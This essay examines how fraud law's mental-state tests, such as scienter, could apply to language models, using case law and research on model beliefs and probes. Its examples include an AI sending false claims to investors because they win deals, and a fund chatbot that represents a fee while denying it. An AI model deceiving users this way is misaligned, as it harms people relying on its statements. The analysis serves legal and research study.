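# Applying legal mental-state requirements such as scienter to AI systems

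## What the law asks about a speaker's state of mind

In law, a misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that harms someone who relies on it. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, falsity alone is often not enough to make the speaker liable. Courts also consider whether the speaker knew the statement was false, believed it was true, or had any good reason to believe it. Lawyers call an element of a claim that depends on these facts a mental-state requirement. The best known is scienter, which makes a false statement fraudulent. It requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and intended it to mislead.

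Judges shaped these requirements around human beings and then extended them to companies, which until recently spoke only through human beings. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make statements of fact to customers and investors, some of them false. Young (2026) writes in *When chatbots mislead* that the English law of misrepresentation depends on human intention and agency, and that autonomous systems challenge both. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. Nobody can therefore sue the model itself, and a court must ask what some person or company knew.

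The Commission's illustration shows why that is awkward. A company lets an AI system write all its messages to investors. The system has learned that false claims about the company's products bring in more agreements, so it makes them. No employee reads the messages before they go out. The company knows that the system is making statements, but nobody there knows of any particular false one. Proving recklessness would require showing that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. Only the software could have known that the statements were false, and whether software can know anything is disputed.

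### The rungs of fault

The modern definition of fraud comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889), a case about a tramway company's prospectus. An Act of Parliament let the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company move its carriages by animal power and, if the Board of Trade consented, by steam. In February 1883 the directors issued a prospectus that said the company had the right to use steam but did not mention the need for consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused its consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit, the common-law action for fraud. The trial judge accepted their testimony that they had thought the prospectus true. The Court of Appeal still held them liable because they had no reasonable ground for thinking so. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision and cleared the directors.

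Lord Herschell's opinion contains the test that lawyers still cite. A false statement is fraudulent if the speaker made it knowingly, or without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". Herschell thought the third case only an instance of the second, since a person who does not care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. The whole test then comes down to whether the speaker honestly believed what they said. Motive drops out: someone who knowingly states a falsehood commits fraud even with no wish to cheat anybody. So does the quality of the speaker's reasoning, because a belief held on bad grounds still defeats the claim if the speaker really held it. (The word "careless" misleads modern readers here. Herschell meant indifference to the truth, and he said expressly that want of care falls far short of fraud.)

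American law follows *Derry* and spells out something that the English formula leaves implicit. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is a summary of the common law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors; it is not legislation, but courts lean on it heavily. Its section 526 defines scienter. As Gergen (2018), in *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit*, sets out the rule, a speaker has scienter in any of three situations:

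- the speaker knows or believes that the matter is not as they represent it;
- the speaker knows that they lack the confidence in the statement's accuracy that they state or imply;
- the speaker knows that they lack the basis for the statement that they state or imply.

Only the first of these requires the speaker to think the statement false. Suppose a surveyor says "I measured the plot and it is two acres" when she only judged it by eye. She may sincerely think that two acres is right, but she is lying about having measured it. Prosser and Keeton explain in their standard treatise that such a speaker deceives the listener more about the extent of the speaker's information than about the fact itself. The Nebraska Supreme Court quoted them in adopting this reasoning in *Nielsen v. Adams* (1986), which is reprinted in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*. For machines that deliver guesses and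 well-documented facts in the same tone, the other two limbs may well matter more than the first. But Gergen points out that all three limbs require a speaker who is conscious of the shortfall, so an overconfident person who has never noticed being overconfident falls outside the section.

*Nielsen* also held that a speaker who knows a statement is false, or is reckless about whether it is true, already has the intent to deceive that fraud requires. A man buying a house asked the seller whether she had had water anywhere else in the basement, and she answered "Absolutely not." Spring rain flooded the basement about a month after he moved in, and behind the panelling he found wall studs that had rotted over years. The jury found for the seller, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury that it must find intent to deceive in addition to knowledge or recklessness.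 A plaintiff must still show that the speaker meant them to rely on the statement. Otherwise, what lawyers call fraudulent intent is mostly a matter of what the speaker believed.

The leading case on scienter in US securities law, *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), concerned auditors. Leston Nay, president of a small Chicago brokerage, took customers' money from 1942 to 1966 for high-yield "escrow" accounts that did not exist. The fraud surfaced when he killed himself in 1968. The customers sued the brokerage's accountants, Ernst & Ernst, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered Nay's rule that only he could open his mail, and that investigating the rule would have exposed the fraud. They accused the firm of "inexcusable negligence" and expressly disclaimed any charge of fraud. Their claim failed because the US Supreme Court held that a private claim for damages under section 10(b)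 of the Securities Exchange Act, the main American provision against securities fraud, requires scienter, which it defined as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud".

A footnote in *Hochfelder* left open whether recklessness was enough. Many lower courts have since used a definition quoted in *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a Cal Corporate Law blog post. Under that definition, recklessness is an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors, where the defendant either knew of the danger or it was so obvious that he must have been aware of it. Formally, "must have been aware" is an inference about the defendant's mind, but it is close to a rule about how people ought to behave. Gergen borrows cleaner definitions from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes. A person knows that a statement is false when practically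 certain that it is, is reckless when consciously disregarding a substantial risk that it is, and is negligent when unaware of a substantial risk that they should have noticed. On these definitions, only knowledge and recklessness are facts about what went on in the person's head.

Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, can also require knowledge or recklessness. In the United States, a public official or public figure who sues must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with spite. Plaintiffs have already tried to prove actual malice against AI companies. English law makes a similar distinction for statements covered by qualified privilege, a defence that protects certain communications made in good faith. In a passage from *Horrocks v Lowe*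 quoted by the legal-research company Alexi, Lord Diplock treats indifference to the truth as equivalent to knowledge of falsity, but does not treat a careless, impulsive or irrational belief that way.

Negligence is the next lower level of fault. The test in a New Mexico jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Negligent misrepresentations*, is whether the speaker had no reasonable ground for believing that the statement was true. The Court of Appeal had applied nearly the same standard to the tramway directors. Herschell saw merit in such a rule for company prospectuses but denied that breaking it amounted to fraud.

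Negligence claims over false information are also narrower than they look. *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* (2011) discusses a search engine that put the wrong date on a news story, which caused heavy financial losses. People had been careless, but nobody was liable. In almost every American state, the economic loss rule, which keeps purely financial harm out of ordinary negligence law, blocked one kind of claim, and a rule that shields suppliers of information from open-ended liability blocked the other. If an employee of a wealthy firm had knowingly planted the same false story and caused the same losses, there would have been securities fraud litigation on a vast scale.

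The least demanding standard is strict liability, which requires no proof of a culpable mental state or carelessness. Lord Bramwell gave two examples in *Derry*. A seller who breaks a warranty is liable whatever he believed, and a material misrepresentation, even if innocent, may entitle the other side to undo the contract. Legislatures choose a standard for each provision. In *Hochfelder* the Court observed that whenever Congress created an express civil claim for investors in the securities statutes of 1933 and 1934, it specified whether the claim rested on knowing conduct, negligence or entirely innocent mistake. The standard can vary even within a section. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that section 17(a) of the 1933 Act requires scienter under its first paragraph, which covers schemes to defraud, but not under the other two.

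### Why fault comes in grades

The oldest reason for asking about a speaker's state of mind is that fraud carries blame. Bramwell was glad to clear five men of good character, and thought that a finding of fraud on such thin evidence would "make all character precarious". Counsel for the directors argued that the remedies differ too, because a person who breaks a contract must make good his words, while a person who commits fraud must bear all the consequences of the deception, which can be much greater. Herschell reached his conclusion with some reluctance, because he wanted directors who ask the public for money to be vigilant and saw much to be said for making them pay for carelessness. But he thought that Parliament should create that liability openly, rather than have courts create it by calling careless people frauds.

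The law also protects some honest errors. Diplock protected even irrational beliefs for the sake of free speech, because the privilege exists for all sorts of people and many of them reason badly. The shield for suppliers of information rests on a related worry, that a single mistake read by thousands could expose its author to unlimited liability.

Deterrence supports the same conclusion, at least for the worst cases. A liar can avoid liability by not lying, but an honest speaker who is sometimes wrong can avoid it only by checking more or saying less, both of which have drawbacks. Gergen analyses the rules of deceit roughly as trade-offs between deterring fraud and saving the costs of gathering information and processing claims, and his history suggests that these trade-offs are easy to get wrong. In the mid-twentieth century, American reformers tried to make the law tougher by dropping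 the old requirement that a fraudster had intended this particular victim to rely on the lie. Later courts, left with rules about justifiable reliance that no longer had a rationale, began to require that the victim's reliance be reasonable, so a fraudster can now escape liability by persuading a judge that no sensible person would have believed the lie. Most of the suits that graduates brought against lower-tier American law schools over misleading employment statistics failed in this way.

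Gergen notes that all but one of the general elements of deceit have become objective. The exception is the defendant's state of mind about whether the statement was false, which is also the hardest element to apply to a chatbot.

### How courts find out what a speaker believed

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so courts infer it from circumstances. Herschell called the ground of an alleged belief "a most important test of its reality". If the belief had no reasonable foundation whatever, a court may conclude that the speaker never held it. Unreasonableness is therefore evidence of fraud, but it does not by itself amount to fraud. A person who shut their eyes to the facts, or purposely avoided asking about them, also had no honest belief.

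The evidence in *Derry* was mixed. The trial judge had watched the directors testify and thought them truthful. One of them, Wilde, was a barrister who also sat on the board of a London tramway company. He knew about the consent requirement, but thought the Board of Trade had in effect consented when it saw the plans and raised no objection. Another, Moore, had relied on what the company's solicitors told the board. But all the directors except Wilde had taken money from the promoters. This made Herschell suspicious, though he was reassured that Wilde had put his name to the same statement. Lord Halsbury was less comfortable. He would have liked to hear from whoever drafted the prospectus, and to learn what the directors had said to each other when a change of form gave the steam power such prominence. Prosser and Keeton later called the Lords' view of the evidence "extremely charitable".

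Modern litigants have more documents with which to show what a defendant believed. The US Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) concerned pharmacies that billed public health programmes at what they reported as their "usual and customary" prices. According to the plaintiffs' evidence, one chain charged $10 for 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug, while reporting prices as high as $108. The lower courts ruled for the pharmacies because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the higher retail price. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and held that scienter depended on what these defendants thought when they submitted the claims. The plaintiffs' evidence of this included a 2006 notice explaining that the phrase covered discounted prices, executives' emails about a "stealthy approach", and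 a warning to staff not to put price matching in writing to stores. The Court sent the cases back without deciding what the pharmacies had in fact believed. It was interpreting a statute, the False Claims Act, but it drew on the Restatement's scienter rules for fraud, according to The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's news site.

Together, *Derry* and this decision show that a test of actual belief protects the tramway director whose belief was unreasonable, but exposes the pharmacist to liability for a claim that looked reasonable if the pharmacist privately thought it was false.

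Courts also make findings about purpose. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the Court of Appeal held that directors had misstated why they were raising a loan, which is a finding about what the directors actually had in mind.

When a court infers what a speaker knew, it can end up applying a negligence standard. Prosser and Keeton concede that when a court concludes that a speaker "must have known that he did not know", it has some leeway to hold the speaker to a reasonable person's standard. The court in *Nielsen* went further, saying that a buyer may recover if a reasonable person in the seller's position could not have honestly believed the statement, and that a deception can establish scienter even if the defendant was unaware of it. This is hard to reconcile with *Derry*, which the same opinion quotes with approval. In practice, fraud and negligence are harder to separate than their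 definitions suggest, even when the speaker is a person who can testify.

### How a language model produces a statement

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next; software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The developer, the company that trains the model, adjusts the numbers inside the function, first by rewarding output that resembles an enormous body of existing writing and then by rewarding answers that people or automated graders prefer. The deployer, the company that offers the model to users, can add instructions and supply reference documents. Newer systems often write out long chains of reasoning or search the web before answering, but they still build the answer piece by piece. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*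 (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that models tend to be accurate on subjects that appear often in the training text and fall back on statistical association where the text is thin. An early version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley himself had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, a subject he had written academic articles about. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, and they read just like true statements. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cautions that "learn" and "hallucinate" are technical terms here, for processes that bear little resemblance to the human ones.

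Someone who uses the law of fraud to judge whether such a system is honest can easily apply the first half of the standard, because anyone with the facts can check whether a statement is false. The second half concerns what the speaker believed. Without it, the standard tests only accuracy. The tramway directors would have failed that test although the Lords found them honest, and a system could pass it by stating truths that it had no basis for. To apply the second half, the tester must find something to stand in for the speaker's belief, whether in the model's internal activity, in its pattern of answers, or in the people who built and deployed it. Every standard above strict liability raises some form of this problem. Even negligence, which ignores what the speaker actually believed, requires somebody whose care a court can measure.

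### A running example

An investment fund puts a chatbot on its website. A customer with $50,000 in the fund asks whether there is a charge for taking money out, and the chatbot answers that withdrawals are free. The customer withdraws everything and loses $2,000 to the fund's 4% charge. The statement was false, the customer relied on it, and the loss is easy to calculate. If a human clerk had given the answer, the remaining question for a fraud claim would be what the clerk believed. The words on the screen and the loss are the same in each of the following variants.

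- Variant A: researchers examine the model's internal activity and find evidence that it represented the 4% fee while it was generating the words "withdrawals are free". The human counterpart is a clerk who denies the fee with the current price list open on the desk.
- Variant B: the answer changes with the wording of the question. Asked "Are withdrawals free?", the chatbot says yes; asked "What is the withdrawal fee?", it says 4%. A clerk who did this might be lying or might be muddled, and cross-examination would be the usual way to find out which.
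- Variant C: the model was unsure. Its internal probabilities were split between a fee and no fee, but it wrote that withdrawals are "definitely" free. A clerk who knowingly passed off a guess as a certainty would have scienter under the second limb of section 526.
- Variant D: the chatbot relied on a document that the fund had supplied, a price list from before the fee existed. A clerk reading from that list would have an honest belief and a fair ground for it. *Derry* would protect the clerk, and the customer's lawyers would turn to whoever left the old list in the system.

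## Whether a language model can believe that a statement is false

The first limb of section 526 covers a speaker who "knows or believes" that the matter is not as stated, so a court usually doesn't need to decide whether the speaker's belief amounted to knowledge. The plainest kind of fraud requires a speaker who said that withdrawals were free while believing that they were not. If the speaker is a chatbot, someone has to decide whether a program can hold beliefs and, if so, whether it held this one when it made the statement. It is also unclear what counts as the speaker. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the arguments over these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which philosophers are unlikely to settle soon enough to help a court.

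### Denial

The simplest view is that a language model has no beliefs, so it cannot believe that a statement is false. *AI and World Models* (2026) takes this view, and many lawyers start from the same assumption. Henderson and colleagues warn readers that their use of words like "lie" does not mean that AI acts consciously or with purpose. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* reaches a similar position by arguing that words mean something only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, which models cannot have. It accepts that readers can still form true beliefs from the output. If that argument is right, the chatbot's "withdrawals are free" is not a false statement until somebody publishes it or reads it.

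People who deny that language models have beliefs usually argue that a model only predicts text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) quote a version of this argument by Murray Shanahan, now at Google DeepMind, and reply that it confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A program trained to predict text might likewise sort true sentences from false ones because this improves its predictions. The reply shows that being trained to predict text does not imply that a model has no beliefs. It does not show that any model has beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to finding that none does.

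Denying that a language model has beliefs also has an odd result in law. The first and third clauses of section 526 require the speaker to know or believe something, so a program without beliefs can never satisfy them. The second, as worded, requires only that the speaker lacked the confidence that the statement implied, although Gergen reads it as covering only speakers who are aware of the lack. Under *Derry v Peek*, a false statement is also fraudulent if the speaker made it without believing it was true. A program without beliefs makes every statement that way, so both tests, read literally, would make every hallucination fraudulent. No court is likely to accept that, since Lord Herschell had in mind a person who could have formed an honest belief and did not. The better reading is that a chatbot without beliefs falls outside the test. It could not be dishonest, but it also could not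 be honest in the sense that cleared the tramway directors, and courts could judge only the people around it. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from this position when they argue for objective standards.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Other philosophers think that belief has little to do with what a system is made of. On Daniel Dennett's view, called interpretationism, anything is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Eric Schwitzgebel defines belief by dispositions. On his account, someone who believes that withdrawals cost 4% is disposed to say so when asked, to use the figure in a calculation and to be surprised by a statement that omits it. Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to feel as well as to act, and a chatbot may have only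 dispositions to act. He has offered a redefined term, "belief*", that leaves out consciousness.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including a numerical probability, ratings on a scale, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers as the model's degree of belief. For the yes-or-no decisions the assumed relationship was

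logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β greater than 0,

where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each question has its own α and β, so questions can differ in how much belief it takes to get a yes, but more belief must always make a yes more likely.

If a model has no settled view of a case, no value of z will fit its answers, but one did fit the answers of the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weak models were much less accurate. Giving z two dimensions instead of one brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

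This is good evidence that strong models have something that functions as a belief, at least about yes-or-no unknowns. It is less reliable for showing whether a model knows a statement is false, because the method infers belief from the model's answers. If a chatbot lied consistently, saying in all 16 ways that withdrawals were free and acting accordingly in every hypothetical decision, the method would count it as sincerely believing the claim. Smolin and Wilder gave their models no reason to mislead anyone, so their results cannot show how often this would happen. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, raises a further objection to interpretationism generally, which is that such a test is too generous and ascribes mental states to artificial systems that do not have them.

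### Belief as an internal representation

Courts can observe plenty of human behaviour but cannot see inside a person's mind. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that the situation is reversed for language models. Paying a model for accurate forecasts will not elicit its honest beliefs, but researchers can inspect and change every number in it. They therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag in generating text. They set four conditions for calling such a tag belief-like, each a matter of degree. Researchers could look for the tag on a sentence such as "The fund charges 4% for withdrawals" with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

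The first test is *accuracy*. The researchers try the probe on sentences the model should get right, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and most of the tags should be correct. They test this because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's competence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking instead for beliefs that were reasonable given what the model had read, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test. Accuracy can be tested only on settled facts, whereas lawsuits tend to be about disputed facts or private ones, such as what one fund charges. Even on settled facts, a probe can score well while tracking another property that goes along with truth, such as being widely believed or easy to check online.

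*Coherence* requires the tags to be logically consistent. If "The fund charges 4% for withdrawals" is tagged true, then "Taking money out of the fund costs 4%" should also be tagged true, and "The fund does not charge 4% for withdrawals" should be tagged false. "The fund charges 4% and Proust was a French author" should be tagged true only if both halves are. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a method that was more than 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly." Errors on negation are especially serious for a fraud claim, because believing that a statement is false means believing its negation.

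*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the tag works across subjects, whether the sentence concerns fund charges, the location of cities or the sizes of numbers. Without it, the researchers would need a separate probe for fund charges, and to train it they would already have to know what the model believed about them, which is what they were trying to find out. The evidence is mildly discouraging, because other researchers found that truth could be marked differently even between sentences about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this condition as the most practical of the four and expect better instruments to make it easier to meet.

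The last condition, *use*, is the closest to what a lawyer would want. The model must rely on the tag when it generates text. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone leaving the house in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the tag on "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model starts to recommend the newspaper, it was using the tag. In the fund example, they could ask the model how much a customer who withdraws $50,000 will receive. Reversing the tag should change the answer from $48,000 to $50,000. If the answer stays the same, the model was not using the tag. Use is harder to show when the model states a falsehood, because a system that deceives also does better with true beliefs, so the tag may be guiding an output that contradicts it.

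Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that any current model passes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire also seem to require.

A tag, or any other internal pattern, may also not be a belief in particular. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes between the concepts active in a system, the propositions it represents, and its attitudes towards those propositions. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. If it does represent a complete proposition, it may believe it, assign it a probability, have it as a goal or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. In Variant A of the running example, activity for "fee" and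 "4%" is therefore not enough to establish a belief. The model might be representing that this fund charges 4%, that other funds do, or that the customer is worried about the fee. Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would produce a running record of a system's attitudes. A court could read such a record much as it reads board minutes, but no one can yet produce one.

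### Beliefs that belong to a character

Shanahan also proposes that when models appear to believe things, they are playing characters, and that a model may be playing a distribution of characters at once rather than one fixed part. On this account, the sentence "withdrawals are free" comes from a character, the fund's helpful assistant. Any belief behind it belongs to that character, as the belief that Duncan must die belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) likens what people learn from a chatbot to what they learn from fiction.

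Whether a language model playing a role keeps beliefs of its own is partly an empirical question, and two groups have reported results that point to different answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed to one of Google's Gemma models a conversation in which a different model had discussed its own consciousness. Before the conversation, the model's internal activity separated factual from non-factual answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). As the conversation went on, the model came to represent the non-factual answers as it had represented the factual ones, and vice versa. Its representations of basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they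 were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth depending on which side was being played. A plainly fictional story changed them far less. Lampinen and colleagues, Shanahan among them, interpret this as role-play that affects the model's representations, not as a change of belief.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) found that playing a character usually did little to change what a model internally treated as true. They had a Llama model speak as ten historical figures and five types of people from particular periods, then tested falsehoods that each character would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief in an aether that carries light. On a probe scale where 0 is the model's average false statement and 1 its average true one, ordinary training to stay in character moved these falsehoods by only 0.05, although the model answered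 questions about its identity in character 98% of the time. When challenged, it stood by the character's claims in 14% of cases. A more intensive form of character training moved the falsehoods by 0.12, and the model then stood by the claims in 62% of cases. Some of the disagreement with Lampinen and colleagues may come from method, since a long conversation in which the model has apparently already taken a position is a different influence from an instruction to be Darwin. Both groups also depend on probes, which Sturgeon and colleagues concede might be tracking something correlated with truth, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text.

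The character view suits fiction better than it suits the fund, because an audience knows that an actor is acting, and the customer with $50,000 has not agreed to watch a performance. The view also misses one kind of deception. A fund could write instructions for an assistant character who has never heard of the 4% charge, and that character would sincerely say that withdrawals are free. A court that found the character honest would have learned nothing about the honesty of the person who wrote the instructions.

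### When the answer depends on the question

In Variant B, the chatbot answers "yes" to "Are withdrawals free?" and "4%" to "What is the withdrawal fee?" Someone who denies that language models have beliefs will attribute the conflicting answers to the prompts resembling different kinds of text. Everyone else has to work out what the chatbot believes about the fee, which depends on how it responds to other wordings of the question.

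Smolin and Wilder investigated this by giving language models the same decision in three ways that should be equivalent: say yes if the probability is above a third; treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm; or accept a bet that wins two points or loses one. The weaker models' answers depended on the version, and these models often required more confidence when the question was phrased as a bet. But the differences were systematic, because the answers still varied with one underlying quantity and only the threshold changed with the wording. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest model. Inconsistent answers therefore do not prove that a model has no belief, any more than they do for people, who are also easily swayed by framing.

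Suppose the customer's lawyers put the question to the chatbot in 16 ways. If 15 answers imply a 4% charge and only the leading question produces "free", the assumption that best predicts its behaviour is that it has the fee right and tends to agree with whoever is asking. That looks like knowledge of falsity, or its functional equivalent. If the answers split eight to eight with no pattern, the chatbot has no belief about the fee. It then spoke without belief in the truth of its answer, which is enough for *Derry* on a literal reading, but it did not know that the answer was false. Results in between are the hardest for a court. Schwitzgebel accepts that a person can be in between believing something and not believing it. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, which is a way of handling doubt about whether a fact exists, but it gives no guidance on what to do when a belief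 is only partly present.

Herrmann and Levinstein would also use a probe to examine the model's internal representations. If the internal tag for the 4% charge stays the same while the answers vary, the wording affects what the chatbot writes but not what it represents. If the tag changes with the wording, either the probe is bad or the model is capricious, in which case they say it is hard to know what the model really believes.

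A model may also have access to a fact in one conversation but not in another. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the time. He locates a neural network's dispositional beliefs in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its occurrent beliefs in the activity those weights produce. A model may thus have the 4% charge stored in its weights and yet generate "free" in a conversation where nothing activated that information. A clerk who read the price list in January and had honestly forgotten it by June is in a similar position. The test in *Derry* is what the speaker believed when speaking, so it should protect that clerk.

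So asking the chatbot again a month later and getting the right answer is weaker evidence than it looks. In a similar experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times from the same starting text, then asked for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which stretch of reasoning the model produced. Evidence from one run still helped to predict the answer in another, but evidence from the same run generally predicted better.

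### The weights, the conversation or the persona

Suppose that the fund's current price list was in the model's training text, but the fund gave the chatbot the old list, as in Variant D. The weights store a 4% charge, while the conversation contains a document listing no charge. Whether the speaker believed its answer then depends on whether the speaker is the weights or the conversation.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, answers that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as believing things, whether or not it really believes them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. He rejects the model defined by its weights because it is an abstract object that stays the same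 throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He rejects the hardware because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from Texas, and each server handles many customers at once. On Chalmers's view, then, the speaker in Variant D was repeating the old price list in good faith.

Beckmann and Butlin accept most of this but disagree about what happens when a company switches models in the middle of a conversation, as some services do to save money or handle hard questions. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every word and uses them to produce later ones. These results can include plans for text it has not yet written. One model, asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", had internal activity for "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the line. A replacement model receives the transcript but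 cannot use the stored results, so it has to reread the conversation and build its own. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then involves two successive minds, whereas Chalmers holds that it involves one continuing thread. The difference could matter a good deal to the customer if the first model represented the 4% charge without mentioning it and the second generated "withdrawals are free". Chalmers's thread may have known about the charge, but Beckmann and Butlin's second speaker did not.

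The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that so little connects one step of a language model's computation to the next that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model stores results from earlier steps and uses them in later ones. They calculate that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters draws on 64,000 separate streams of earlier information when it produces the 101st word.

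They also add two candidates based on personas, which are stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that a model can settle into. Under the first, each stretch of a conversation in a single persona is a mind. Under the second, the assistant persona is one mind that appears in every conversation where the model adopts it, which is probably how most customers think of "the fund's chatbot". Personas may be a good explanation of why a chatbot is helpful or becomes hostile, but they are poor candidates for holding a belief about a charge, because two conversations in the same persona can contain different price lists.

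The conversation best fits a rule about belief at the time of speaking, though Smolin and Wilder's measurements suggest that the weights still deserve some attention. Beckmann and Butlin explain that when a model processes the same transcript again, it reproduces its original internal activity almost exactly. This gives the conversation a practical advantage too, because an investigator with the transcript and the weights could reconstruct the speaker's state at the moment of the false statement, which nobody could do for the directors in *Derry*. The developer would need to have kept the old weights, and the deployer complete logs. Neither company controls everything that went into that state, since the developer made the weights, the deployer supplied the instructions and documents, and the customer wrote half of the conversation.

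### How much belief the law needs

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) suggests that much of this problem can be avoided, because the law often disregards hidden states of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a court enforced an offer that the seller said was a joke, because the buyer could reasonably take it seriously. The law treated the seller as intending what his words reasonably conveyed. Rane expects courts to judge a chatbot's words the same way, by how a reasonable person would have understood them. This test works for contracts, and it settles what the fund's chatbot told the customer, but it does not settle whether there was fraud. The tramway prospectus was false on any reasonable reading, yet the directors won because they believed it was true.

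Fraud requires an inner state, but no precedent decides whether functional belief is enough or whether conscious experience is also required. Courts have never had to decide this because the two occur together in humans. In *Supervalu*, the documents showed what information the pharmacies had and how they acted on it, which is evidence of functional belief. Nobody had to prove that an executive was conscious of anything.

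Chalmers offers a vocabulary for asking only about function. Besides quasi-beliefs, he describes generalized attitudes, which do not require a mind. For example, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this approach avoids the interesting problem by leaving experience out, and that someone will eventually have to say whether the beliefs are real. Lawyers might worry instead that if functional belief requires so little, a fund's billing database "knows" about the 4% charge, and every wrong answer from a chatbot connected to it becomes a lie. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions help avoid this result. A thermostat fails coherence because it cannot represent that the room is *not* at 60 degrees and that it is raining, and a database entry that plays no part in the chatbot's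 answer fails use.

Whether functional belief is enough depends on which purpose of the mental-state requirement a court has in mind. Functional belief can separate lies from honest mistakes, because it distinguishes a chatbot that represented the 4% charge and generated the opposite from one that read the wrong price list. It also serves deterrence if the penalty falls on a company, since a developer can retrain a model whose output contradicts what it represents more directly than it can cure ignorance of a particular fund's charges. But a court that found functional belief would still need to find a person to blame, because a program has no reputation to lose, unlike the tramway directors, and, if the deniers are right, has no mind that could deserve the loss.

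## Whether a model can intend to deceive

Even if a court accepts that the fund's chatbot internally represented the 4% charge while telling the customer that withdrawals were free, scienter would still require an aim to mislead. Actors, and teachers who write true-or-false tests, produce sentences they know are false without trying to mislead anyone. A chatbot might do the same when a customer asks for a list of common investing myths.

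The law of deceit requires only a fairly limited intention. Besides knowledge or recklessness, *Nielsen* required only that the speaker meant the listener to rely on the statement. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) sets out Viscount Maugham's English version of the test, in which the speaker must intend the plaintiff to act on the false statement. It also cites the view that a speaker has this intention if they know the plaintiff is almost certain to act on the statement, whatever the speaker hopes will happen.

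### Direct, means-end and oblique intent

Ashton based definitions of intent for algorithms on criminal law rather than psychology or ethics, so that a developer's idea of intent might match a judge's. Under these definitions, a system doesn't need to be conscious to have intent, but it must be able to observe the world, choose between actions, predict their results with its own causal model, and prefer some outcomes to others.

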